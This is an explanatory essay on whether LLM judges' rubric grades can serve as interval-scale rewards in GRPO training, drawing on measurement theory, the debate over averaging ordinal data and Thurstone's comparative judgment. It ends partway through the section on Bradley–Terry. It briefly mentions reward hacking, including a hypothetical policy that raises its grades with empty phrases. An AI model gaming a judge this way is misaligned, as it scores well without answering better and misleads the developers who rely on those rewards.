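# Can rubric grades from LLM judges serve as interval-scale rewards in reinforcement learning?

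## How a judge's grade becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short script can often calculate the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. No such script exists for medical advice or essays, so developers often have a second language model read each answer and return a grade, such as 7 out of 10.

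The training algorithm then averages and subtracts these grades, and usually divides by their spread. This arithmetic assumes that the difference in quality between a 7 and an 8 is one fifth of the difference between a 2 and a 7. That may be correct, but a language model doesn't measure quality the way a thermometer measures temperature, and its grades may only rank the answers. If so, part of what the model being trained learns comes from the spacing of the numbers on the grading scale rather than from the quality of its answers.

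### Judges and rubrics

Researchers call the grading model a judge. It may be an ordinary chat model prompted to grade, or a model trained for grading. They call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over its possible answers to a prompt.

*Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a blog post by cameronrwolfe, describes the usual set-ups. In pointwise grading the judge gives a single answer a number, and in pairwise comparison it picks the better of two answers. The post also lists known biases of judges, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to bunch grades, so that a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 may output mostly 3s. Bunching suggests that the grades may not be evenly spaced, since a grade given to most of the answers may well cover a wider range of quality than the grades next to it.

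A rubric is the set of written criteria the judge applies. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a seven-item rubric for a chemistry exercise about neutralizing soda lime with hydrochloric acid. The item for the correct final volume of acid, 133.04 cm³, is labeled "essential" and has a weight of 5, while the item for consistent units is labeled "optional" and has a weight of 2.

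There are two quite different ways to get a number out of such a list, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both. In one, the judge answers yes or no to every criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weights of the satisfied criteria and divides by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one gets 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

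In the other method, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single overall grade from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose weights, but any distance between a 7 and an 8 comes from the judge model and isn't written down anywhere. In the checklist, a person wrote down that an essential criterion counts a bit more than three times as much as an optional one, and anyone can dispute that.

### From a grade to a change in probabilities

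Much recent work with judges trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. For a simpler example, suppose there are four answers and the judge grades them 2, 7, 8 and 9.

Most implementations first squeeze the grades into the range from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 does this for a scale from 1 to 10, and the four rewards become 0.11, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.89. The rewards then enter an update of the following form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts at the core of all policy-gradient methods:

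$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives this answer to this prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The factor $A$, called the advantage, is a single number whose sign determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely and whose size scales the update.

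One could use the raw reward as $A$. But rewards between 0 and 1 are never negative, so every sampled answer would get a push upwards, good or bad, and learning would depend on the good ones getting a bigger push. Subtracting a baseline cures this. A baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it much less noisy. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a whole second network to predict the baseline. GRPO simply takes the average reward of the group, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

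$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four answers have a mean grade of 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.69. Rescaling the grades to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change the advantages, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The last column of the table is based on a toy model in which the policy can write only these four answers, each with a probability of 25 per cent. One small training step adds a tenth of each answer's advantage to the logarithm of its probability, then rescales the four probabilities to sum to 100 per cent.

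| Grade | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.50 | −1.67 | 21.1% |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 25.3% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 26.3% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 27.3% |

A real policy shares its parameters among all possible answers, so its probabilities will not change this neatly, but the weights on the four answers are still the ones in the table.

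These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four, as in *FairJudge* (2026). Dividing by three instead would shrink all four advantages by about 13 per cent. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions differ. Many implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves two consequences of the formula. First, the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so one answer's advantage can rise only if others fall. Second, every token of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or to filler. The judge's grade is therefore the only information about an answer's quality that the update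 uses. If all answers in a group get the same grade, their advantages are all zero and the update gets no information.

The answers graded 2 and 7 end up 1.86 apart in advantage, and each further grade point adds 0.37. This five-to-one ratio comes directly from the grades. The update pushes the answer graded 7 up slightly, but only because the 2 lowers the mean to 6.5. If the judge had given the worst answer a 5, the order would be unchanged, but the 7 would fall below the mean and the update would push that answer down. *GOPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative that uses only ranks, says the standard advantage encodes *cardinal* information about rewards, meaning information about amounts as well as order.

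Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it compares distances between grades within a group but does not keep the value of a grade point fixed from one prompt to the next. In a group with grades 7, 7, 7 and 8, the one-point difference becomes a difference of 2.31 in advantage, about six times its value above. Some researchers dislike the resulting emphasis on prompts where the rewards barely differ, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. The textbook notes a drawback to dropping it, since those prompts may be the hard ones, where a rare good answer carries a lot of signal.

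Two brakes keep the policy from running off after the rewards. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. The other brake is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In outline, GRPO maximizes

$$\text{(clipped advantage term)} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

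where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). One can read $\beta$ as a price: it fixes how much advantage a given amount of drift has to bring in. The purpose, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, is to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without answering better. The same paper observes that some recent work omits the penalty, and according to the textbook many training set-ups for reasoning models switch it off entirely. Without it, less stands between the policy and whatever is odd about the judge's grades.

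### Four kinds of scale

Whether the five-to-one ratio means anything depends on what kind of scale the grades are on. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed the standard classification of scales in 1946. On a *nominal* scale, numbers are only labels, like bus route numbers. An *ordinal* scale adds order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an *interval* scale, differences can be compared too. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point where water freezes. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, as weight does, so one object can be twice as heavy as another.

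GRPO does not need grades on a ratio scale, because subtracting the group mean removes the zero point. A sensible judge's grades are surely at least roughly ordinal. The dispute is over whether differences between grades can also be meaningfully compared, as on an interval scale, and whether the algorithm uses such comparisons. A problem arises only if the algorithm relies on comparisons that the grades do not support. Interval grades would therefore be safe in standard GRPO, and merely ordinal grades would be safe in an algorithm that uses only their order.

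The table shows that standard GRPO uses differences, which answers the second part. The first part is much harder. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls treating ordinal scores as interval data a modelling error that produces systematic inversions in estimated effects and that more data cannot fix. That warning concerns leaderboards, where the average grade determines which finished model ranks higher. In training, the average determines which answers the update encourages, so the problem seems to carry over, though a wrong leaderboard ranking is not in itself evidence of a worse policy.

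### What recent training set-ups do with grades

Papers from 2026 mostly don't address whether judges' grades form an interval scale. Gu and colleagues, for example, use the grades as rewards without testing this. In their standard GRPO run, a judge (the open model Qwen3-14B) compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it from 1 to 10. They rescale the grade to the range from 0 to 1 and use it as the reward, with four answers per prompt. In a second run, they give the judge a rubric instead. Under their template for rubric-based grading, an answer that violates several criteria should get a lower score and one that satisfies all of them a higher score. The template specifies how to order answers, but not what separates a 6 from a 7 or whether that step should match the one from 9 to 10. Gu and colleagues do criticize rewards of this kind, because a single number doesn't show which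 part of an answer went wrong and because judges can be badly calibrated, and their own method avoids them.

In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) train models to predict the next step in unusual medical cases. Their judge grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, specificity, grounding in the case and completeness. The grades get weights of 3, 1, 2 and 1, and the weighted sum, divided by its maximum of 14, is the reward for GRPO with eight answers per prompt. On correctness, the formula puts half-correct midway between wrong and correct, and it makes one point of correctness worth three points of specificity. Ben Shoham and colleagues chose the weights in advance and say they do not know how sensitive the trained models are to them. Training raised next-step accuracy from 55.2 to 66.7 per cent for the largest of their three models, but this does not show that the distances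 between rewards were right. Whenever the rewards for a prompt's eight answers differ, the best-graded answer gets a positive advantage and the worst-graded a negative one under any spacing, and that alone may teach a model a good deal.

Checklists of yes-or-no criteria become rewards in the same way. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the criteria and weights them: 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue, 1 for non-critical polish. These weights are labels in order of importance, but the formula treats them as amounts. The weighted score then serves "directly as the reward" in GRPO. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages such scores over several rubrics for the same prompt to get the policy's reward. Averaging further assumes that a tenth of a point means the same under each rubric.

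*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists requirements for a rubric reward that GRPO can use well. The reward should vary whenever answers differ in quality, be monotonic so that better performance on the rubric always receives a higher reward, preserve partial credit, and account for how many criteria a prompt has. The list does not include equal spacing. Any spacing that keeps the answers in order would satisfy the first three requirements, even though GRPO would compute a different update from each.

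## What measurement theory requires of an interval scale

Treating grades as an interval scale requires showing that equal differences between grades represent equal differences in quality. Psychologists faced the same problem with loudness and attitudes, and they and mathematicians spent decades working out what could justify such a claim. The fullest answer is the representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in 1971 in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*.

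### From observations to numbers

The theory starts with observations that involve no numbers. We can hold two rods side by side to see which is longer, or lay two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. Measuring length means giving each rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. The theory defines a scale as a map that preserves the observed relations, which mathematicians call a homomorphism.

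Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divided the work into two problems. One is to prove that a suitable map exists. The theorist lists conditions on the observations, called axioms (for example, if rod A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C), and proves that whenever the axioms hold, numbers with the right properties exist. This is a representation theorem. The other problem is how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. With length, only the unit is free. Multiplying every length by the same constant turns metres into feet and does no harm, but squaring every length would break the match between laying rods end to end and adding. A proof of this kind is a uniqueness theorem, and the changes that it leaves open are the permissible transformations. They determine the type of scale:

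| Scale | Permissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving relabelling: other numbers in the same order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Affine changes: multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Celsius to Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Metres to feet |

Numbers can easily seem to contain more information than the observations behind them. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a procedure that turns a preference ranking into numbers as the items come in. The first item gets an arbitrary number, a second item gets half a point more if it is better, and any item that falls between two others gets the average of their numbers. Suppose a judge can only rank four answers, from A (worst) to D (best). If they come in the order A, D, B, C and A gets a 1, the procedure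 gives B 1.25, C 1.375 and D 1.5. If C comes in before B, then B gets 1.125 and C gets 1.25. Both sets of numbers match the ranking, but the largest step is from A to B in the first and from C to D in the second. The sizes of the steps therefore depend on the order of arrival, not on how much the answers differ in quality.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation. A statement can be meaningful in this sense and still be absurd, such as the claim that a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane, which is false in both metres and feet.

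That example comes from Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. They also compare five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome. The mean for Paris is lower in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16), so the comparison of means is meaningful. The geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, is higher for Paris in Celsius but lower in Fahrenheit, so which city has the higher geometric mean depends on the temperature scale used.

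In the previous section, the answer graded 7 was above its group's average until the worst grade changed from 2 to 5. If the grades form an interval scale, "this answer is above average" is a meaningful statement, because every positive affine transformation keeps the 7 above the average. If the grades are only ordinal, changing the 2 to a 5 is a permissible relabelling because it preserves their order, so the statement is not meaningful, even though GRPO relies on it.

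Suppes and Zinnes show that one has to test whether a whole statement is meaningful on a given scale, rather than allow or forbid addition on that scale altogether. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that Monday's and Tuesday's high temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's, because shifting the zero point can reverse the answer. But it is meaningful to say that January was warmer than February on average, even though this also requires addition.

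### Comparing steps

The most direct evidence about differences would be judgments of differences. Instead of grading, the judge would answer questions such as "is the step from A to B larger than the step from C to D?" Suppes and Zinnes give seven axioms for judgments of this form. If the judge's replies satisfy them, there is a number $u$ for every answer such that

$$\text{step } A \to B \;\text{ is at least as large as step } C \to D \iff u(B) - u(A) \;\ge\; u(D) - u(C)$$

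and these numbers are unique up to an affine change, which makes the scale an interval scale.

A developer could test several of the axioms directly. For example, given four answers W, X, Y and Z, ordered from worst to best, a judge that rates the step from W to X as no larger than the step from Y to Z must also rate the step from W to Y as no larger than the step from X to Z, because each new step is the old one plus the step from X to Y. If the judge fails this check, no numbers assigned to the answers will have differences that match all its comparisons.

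A shortcut is to ask the judge only for midpoints. If it puts B midway between A and C, C midway between B and D, and D midway between C and E, it should also put C midway between A and E. Suppes and Zinnes complained that experimenters too seldom ran this check, without which there was no real guarantee that the midpoints formed a scale.

The other axioms are less practical. One requires that for any two answers there is another exactly halfway between them in quality, so the set of answers has to be infinite. With only a few answers, even perfectly consistent judgments don't determine the spacing precisely. Suppes and Zinnes give an example with three items whose values are 1, 1.5 and 3. If the first two values are fixed, we know only that the second step is larger than the first, so the third item could have any value above 2. With 20 or more items, and no step much larger or smaller than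 the rest, the values can vary only a little. A GRPO group of four or eight answers would therefore determine the scale only loosely by itself.

Suppes and Zinnes suggest a remedy that chemists use when they weigh a sample against a standard set of weights. The developer would first prepare a series of reference answers, each better than the last by what the judge considers an equal step, and then have the judge place every new answer between two of them. Smaller steps give finer measurements. None of the training set-ups in the previous section works this way, and building such a series for each prompt would be a lot of work.

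Suppes and Zinnes also point out that one can infer differences from how often people choose one thing over another, or from how much they would pay to swap one for the other. The first method, which is related to Louis Thurstone's statistical model of comparisons, requires assumptions about noise, and the second requires assumptions about money.

### Trading one quality against another

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require physically adding objects together, as when rods are laid end to end. The physicist Norman Campbell had argued in the first half of the century that psychologists could not measure sensations at all, because sensations such as loudness can't be added this way. *Measurement in Science*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, illustrates Luce and Tukey's method, additive conjoint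 measurement, with a gas whose temperature and pressure together determine its volume. If the order of the volumes has the right pattern, that order alone is enough to construct additive scales for both temperature and pressure.

For a judge, the two attributes might be correctness and clarity. The developer writes answers for every combination of levels, and the judge only has to rank the combinations. The developer then checks whether points $f$ for correctness and $g$ for clarity can be chosen so that the sum $f + g$ gives the same order.

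A first condition is that more correctness is always better at any level of clarity, and the other way round. This is called single cancellation, and it shows only that each attribute has a consistent order. The condition with some bite is double cancellation. For any three levels $a, b, c$ of one attribute and $x, y, z$ of the other:

$$\text{if } (a,y) \succeq (b,x) \text{ and } (b,z) \succeq (c,y), \text{ then } (a,z) \succeq (c,x)$$

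where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". To see why, write the two premises as $f(a)+g(y) \ge f(b)+g(x)$ and $f(b)+g(z) \ge f(c)+g(y)$. Add them, and $f(b)$ and $g(y)$ cancel, which leaves $f(a)+g(z) \ge f(c)+g(x)$.

Here is an invented set of grades that breaks the condition:

| | Unclear | Fairly clear | Very clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Half right | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Fully right | 6 | 8 | 10 |

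The grades increase along every row and down every column, but the judge weighs clarity against correctness inconsistently. It grades a mostly wrong, fairly clear answer (4) above a half-right, unclear one (3), so going from unclear to fairly clear counts for more than going from mostly wrong to half right. It also grades a half-right, very clear answer (9) above a fully right, fairly clear one (8), so the next step in clarity counts for more than the next step in correctness. Both steps in clarity together should then count for more than both steps in correctness, and the mostly wrong, very clear answer should get a higher grade than the fully right, unclear one. Instead, the first gets a 5 and the second a 6.

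No assignment of points to correctness and clarity gives totals in this order. Relabelling the grades without changing their order doesn't help, since the argument used only that order. If the judge swapped the 5 and the 6, points of 0, 4 and 6 for correctness and 0, 5 and 8 for clarity would give totals in the same order as the grades across the whole table.

A judge that violates double cancellation may still be sensible. For example, clarity may be worth little when the answer is wrong. Scales can also combine in ways other than addition. Rizza describes a model of how well rats solve problems that adds the scales for hunger and reward, then multiplies the sum by the scale for earlier learning. But a reward that adds up weighted criteria, as many rubric rewards do, assumes that the criteria contribute independently. Even passing the test on a three-by-three table would not determine the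 spacing exactly, which again requires attributes with many finely graded levels.

### Choosing among lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived interval-scale numbers in the 1940s from choices under risk. To apply their method to a judge, we would assign a utility of 0 to the worst answer W and 1 to the best answer B. We would then offer the judge a choice between an intermediate answer M for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability $p$ and W otherwise. The value of $p$ at which the judge is indifferent, say 0.8, is the utility of M.

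This works only if the judge's choices are consistent. The judge must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not form a cycle. No answer may be so bad that the judge would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. If the judge prefers one lottery to another, it must still prefer the first when a coin flip may replace either with the same third lottery. This last condition is the independence axiom, which people often violate. If these conditions hold, the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and the utilities are unique up to an affine transformation. Rizza describes a later version from *Foundations of Measurement* that derives both the utilities and the probabilities from a single ranking of gambles.

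Reinforcement learning needs numbers of this kind. For a prompt $x$, the algorithm tries to increase the expected reward

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Since a policy is a probability distribution over answers, it is literally a lottery, and expected reward ranks these lotteries. Imagine one policy that always writes an answer graded 7, and another that writes an answer graded 9 in 70 per cent of cases and one graded 2 in the rest. The expected grades are 7 and 6.9, so the steady policy wins. Relabel the 7 as a 6, which leaves the order of the answers alone, and the risky policy wins. The original grades imply that a sure 7 is worth exactly as much as a 71 per cent chance of a 9 with a 2 otherwise. Nobody asked the judge whether it would take that bet. If a policy could always write the best answer, the order of the answers would be enough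 to identify it, but a policy in training is always spreading its probability over better and worse ones.

An interval scale built by comparing differences in quality might still be the wrong one for expected reward. A doctor could agree that one answer lies exactly halfway in quality between a dangerous answer and an excellent one, and still strongly prefer it to a coin flip between those two. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a junior professor may gain as much satisfaction from a rise of $50 a week as a better-paid colleague gains from $100. Dollars are a good scale for money, but satisfaction needs a different one. It is therefore not enough for grades to be on an interval scale, because expected reward depends on the differences that determine which risks are worth taking.

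### The quarrel over averages

Not everyone accepts that a number's scale type should limit which statistics people compute from it. Stevens began this dispute in 1946, and *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarizes his argument. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so researchers should use only statistics that don't depend on which unit they choose. For ordinal data, this principle allows the median but not the mean. Stevens nevertheless conceded in his 1946 article that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results.

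The statistician Frederic Lord mocked the rule in 1953 with a story about football shirts. A professor sells shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician averages them and calculates how unlikely such a low average would be if the machine were fair. The professor objects that the numbers are only labels and can't be averaged. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", meaning that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

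Lord's calculation is plainly useful, so there must be a flaw in either Stevens's rule or Lord's story. In 2009 Scholten and Borsboom argued that the flaw is in the story. Ferrante and colleagues, who rely on their analysis, explain that the average gives information about the machine and whether someone has tampered with it, but not about the players. Scholten and Borsboom could construct a proper interval scale for the machine's bias.

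The distinction is useful for judges. If a judge's average grade for a fixed set of answers drops from 7.4 to 6.1 after a change to its prompt, we can say that the judge's behaviour has changed without any theory of quality. But the claim that a policy's answers improved by 1.3 points is about the quality of the answers, and Lord's story does not justify it.

Joel Michell, a psychologist and historian of measurement, objects more broadly that psychologists mostly assumed that the attributes they studied had quantitative structure and went straight to assigning numbers. Whether an attribute has that structure is an empirical question. Stevens made it easy to skip by defining measurement as assigning numerals according to rules. Michell, a realist, holds that measurement estimates ratios that exist whether or not anyone measures them, so if an attribute has no such ratios, there is nothing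 to estimate. Essay quality may be such an attribute. Some essays may be better than others without there being any fact about how much better, in which case the equally spaced grades would not measure quality, even inaccurately.

The opposite view is that there need not be such a fact. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. *Measurement in Science* lists several problems with this view, including that it makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable. This makes the view unworkable for LLM judges. If "quality" meant whatever grade the judge outputs, a policy that learned to raise its grades with empty phrases would by definition be writing better answers, and reward hacking could not exist.

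Stevens's own position was milder. According to the encyclopedia, he saw a scale as a formal scheme that scientists adopt because it is useful for describing data. He defended a ratio scale of loudness partly because it gave a simple law connecting people's ratings, namely that loudness equals volume times density. Thermometers offer some support for this view. Different liquids expand unevenly relative to one another as they warm, and Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there was no fact about which one expands uniformly until physicists chose a standard.

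The best defence available for grades seems to be that they are "interval enough" because they work, but a developer who says this should have evidence that depends on the spacing between grades. Correctly predicting which of two *improvements* people consider larger would be such evidence, and so would predicting which gambles they accept. Predicting which of two answers people prefer would not, because every order-preserving relabelling of the grades gives the same predictions.

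### A dispute about search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have been arguing over these questions since 2017, and their problem is similar to that of grading answers. They score each page of search results and average the scores over many queries. One popular score, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. A page gets 1 if its first result is relevant, 0.5 if the first relevant result is in second place, and 0 if no result is relevant.

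Norbert Fuhr objected that reciprocal rank makes the drop from first place to second as large as the drop from second place to nothing at all, so it is only ordinal and should not be averaged. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr later extended the argument to most of the field's scores. Their remedy, "intervalization", lists every possible page of results, sorts the pages by the original score and uses each page's position in the sorted list as its new score. On average, switching to the new scores changed about a quarter of the verdicts on whether two search systems differed significantly. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) also finds that average precision, another common score, is not an interval scale, and concludes that its mean over queries is a mean of ordinal values.

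Moffat replies that one may turn categories into any numbers, provided that there is an outside reason for each number. For example, a university might pay its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Although the ranks are ordinal and there is no "average professor", the average salary is meaningful. Similarly, if a company found that users would pay 1 cent for a page with a relevant result in first place, half a cent for second place and a third of a cent for third, reciprocal rank would be an interval scale for the value of a page to those users.

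Ferrante and colleagues answered that the salaries are not an interval scale either, because they are not equally spaced, so one can't compute their mean. Moffat's *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) turned this into a quiz. The first question is the average of eight plain numbers (812.5). Each later question adds some information about the numbers, and the last reveals that they are the salaries of eight professors at a university with only those four pay levels. Ferro confirmed by email that the last question has no legitimate answer. The dispute had already reached peer review in November 2022, when a search conference sent senior reviewers guidelines warning that averaging reciprocal rank requires an interval scale.

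Moffat has the better argument about equal spacing. Ferrante and colleagues rely on the solvability axiom, which guarantees enough objects to mark off equal steps while constructing a scale, but that doesn't mean the values in use have to be evenly spaced. A Celsius thermometer is still an interval scale in a week when the only readings are 3, 4 and 9 degrees. Intervalization also makes a drop from position 99 to 100 as bad as a drop from 1 to 2 when applied to reciprocal rank, and hardly any user would agree with that. Replacing a judge's grades with evenly spaced ranks would likewise make the steps numerically equal without anyone having measured them.

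But Ferrante and colleagues are right that a rationale for the numbers doesn't guarantee an interval scale. Salaries are an easy case because a dollar is the same amount at every rank. Usefulness has no such unit, and we can easily invent a plausible user for each of several incompatible scores. Moffat accepts that data about what users find useful could show a score to be unsuitable, so the two sides are perhaps closer than the tone of their papers suggests.

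They agree entirely about the case that matters most here, Moffat's example of a merely ordinal scale on which hospital patients rate their pain from one to ten. If a patient reported an eight yesterday and a four today, the pain has decreased, but we can't conclude that it has halved, or even that it "has gone down by four". No outside fact fixes the distance between pain ratings the way the payroll does for professors.

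### A bare grade from 1 to 10

A judge that grades an answer 7 out of 10 is in the same position as the patient. It has not compared any steps or turned down any lotteries, and the equal spacing of whole numbers doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced in quality. *Measurement in Science* uses almost the same example, people who rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, to show that numerical intervals don't always carry information. The grades alone establish only an order, but developers can supply the missing evidence, and some rubrics at least state what each point is for.

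Language models may be worse than people at using numeric scales. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes work by Licht and colleagues on political science data, in which models that scored one item at a time bunched their scores around a few values. The resulting distributions did not match scores derived from human comparisons. The paper concludes that the scale itself becomes a source of error, because a model doesn't use the numbers as a human rater does.

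An interval scale must also put answers in the right order, which grades don't guarantee. Numbers always form a consistent order, so grades will look consistent even if the judge would rank A above B, B above C and C above A in pairwise comparisons of the same answers. Testing whether grades order answers by quality requires answers whose quality is known independently.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports a check of this kind, using answers that a benchmark had already marked as correct or incorrect. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges who did not see the right answer gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. The gap of 1.59 points shows that the judges could tell right from wrong to some extent, but not how often they got the order right, since many wrong answers may have outscored right ones. Averaging the grades also treats them as interval data already.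 A test of order alone would pair each correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question and count how often the correct one gets the higher grade.

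## Thurstone, Likert and the evidence from human ratings

Counts of how often one answer beats another can be used to calculate the distances between answers, as well as to check a judge's ordering. The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to do this in 1927. Five years later Rensis Likert proposed a far less laborious method, in which people tick one of five boxes and researchers treat the boxes as the numbers 1 to 5. Likert's method became the standard one, and grading answers from 1 to 10 descends from it. Psychologists never agreed on whether its success was justified, but their dispute produced most of the evidence on what happens when people average ratings.

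### Distances from inconsistency

People are inconsistent, and Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, made that the basis of measurement. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens many times will sometimes prefer A and sometimes B. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If the typical values are close together, the choices split almost evenly. If they are far apart, the fluctuations rarely reverse the order. We can therefore work backwards from the split to the distance:

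$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and $r$ is the correlation between the fluctuations. The number $x_{12}$ is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the share of comparisons that specimen 1 wins.

With a separate correlation for every pair, this equation has more unknowns than any experiment could determine, so Thurstone listed five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large for every specimen. Their common size becomes the unit of measurement, and the formula shrinks to

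$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\; x_{12}$$

If answer A beats answer B in 76 per cent of comparisons, $x_{12}$ is 0.706 and the distance between them is 1.00. A rate of 92 per cent gives a distance of 2.00. The scale can be tested by checking whether distances add. If A beats B 76 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C about 92 per cent of the time. A ranking of A, B and C is not enough to predict that rate. The estimates are rough, however, because with 100 comparisons the standard error of a 76 per cent rate is about four percentage points, and one standard error either way gives distances from 0.8 to 1.2.

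The interval property comes from the normal curve and the equal fluctuations. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing that makes one specimen's fluctuations normal. Whether the same spacing makes every other specimen's fluctuations normal is an empirical question. He thought the normal curve agreed closely with the data and that a rectangular distribution would fail badly, but he admitted he had no proof that only the normal curve would work.

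The assumption of equal fluctuations is the harder one to defend. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. B fluctuates one and a half times as much as A, and C one and a half times as much as B. People prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time, and C to B just as often. Case V would make the two steps equal, but the step from B to C is one and a half times as long as the step from A to B. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone gave a criterion for deciding whether a set of data allows the simpler formula.

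A good fit is not enough to justify Thurstone's Case V. The manual for Revelle's statistical software applies it to 100 random rankings and reports a fit that is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". Random rankings split every pair about evenly, which is what the model predicts when all items are equally good.

Thurstone also applied the law to groups, as in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), where each person compared each pair once. The spread then includes differences in taste between people. He considered it safe to use the law this way as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices".

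### Bradley and Terry's version

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that replaces the normal curve with the very similar logistic curve:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

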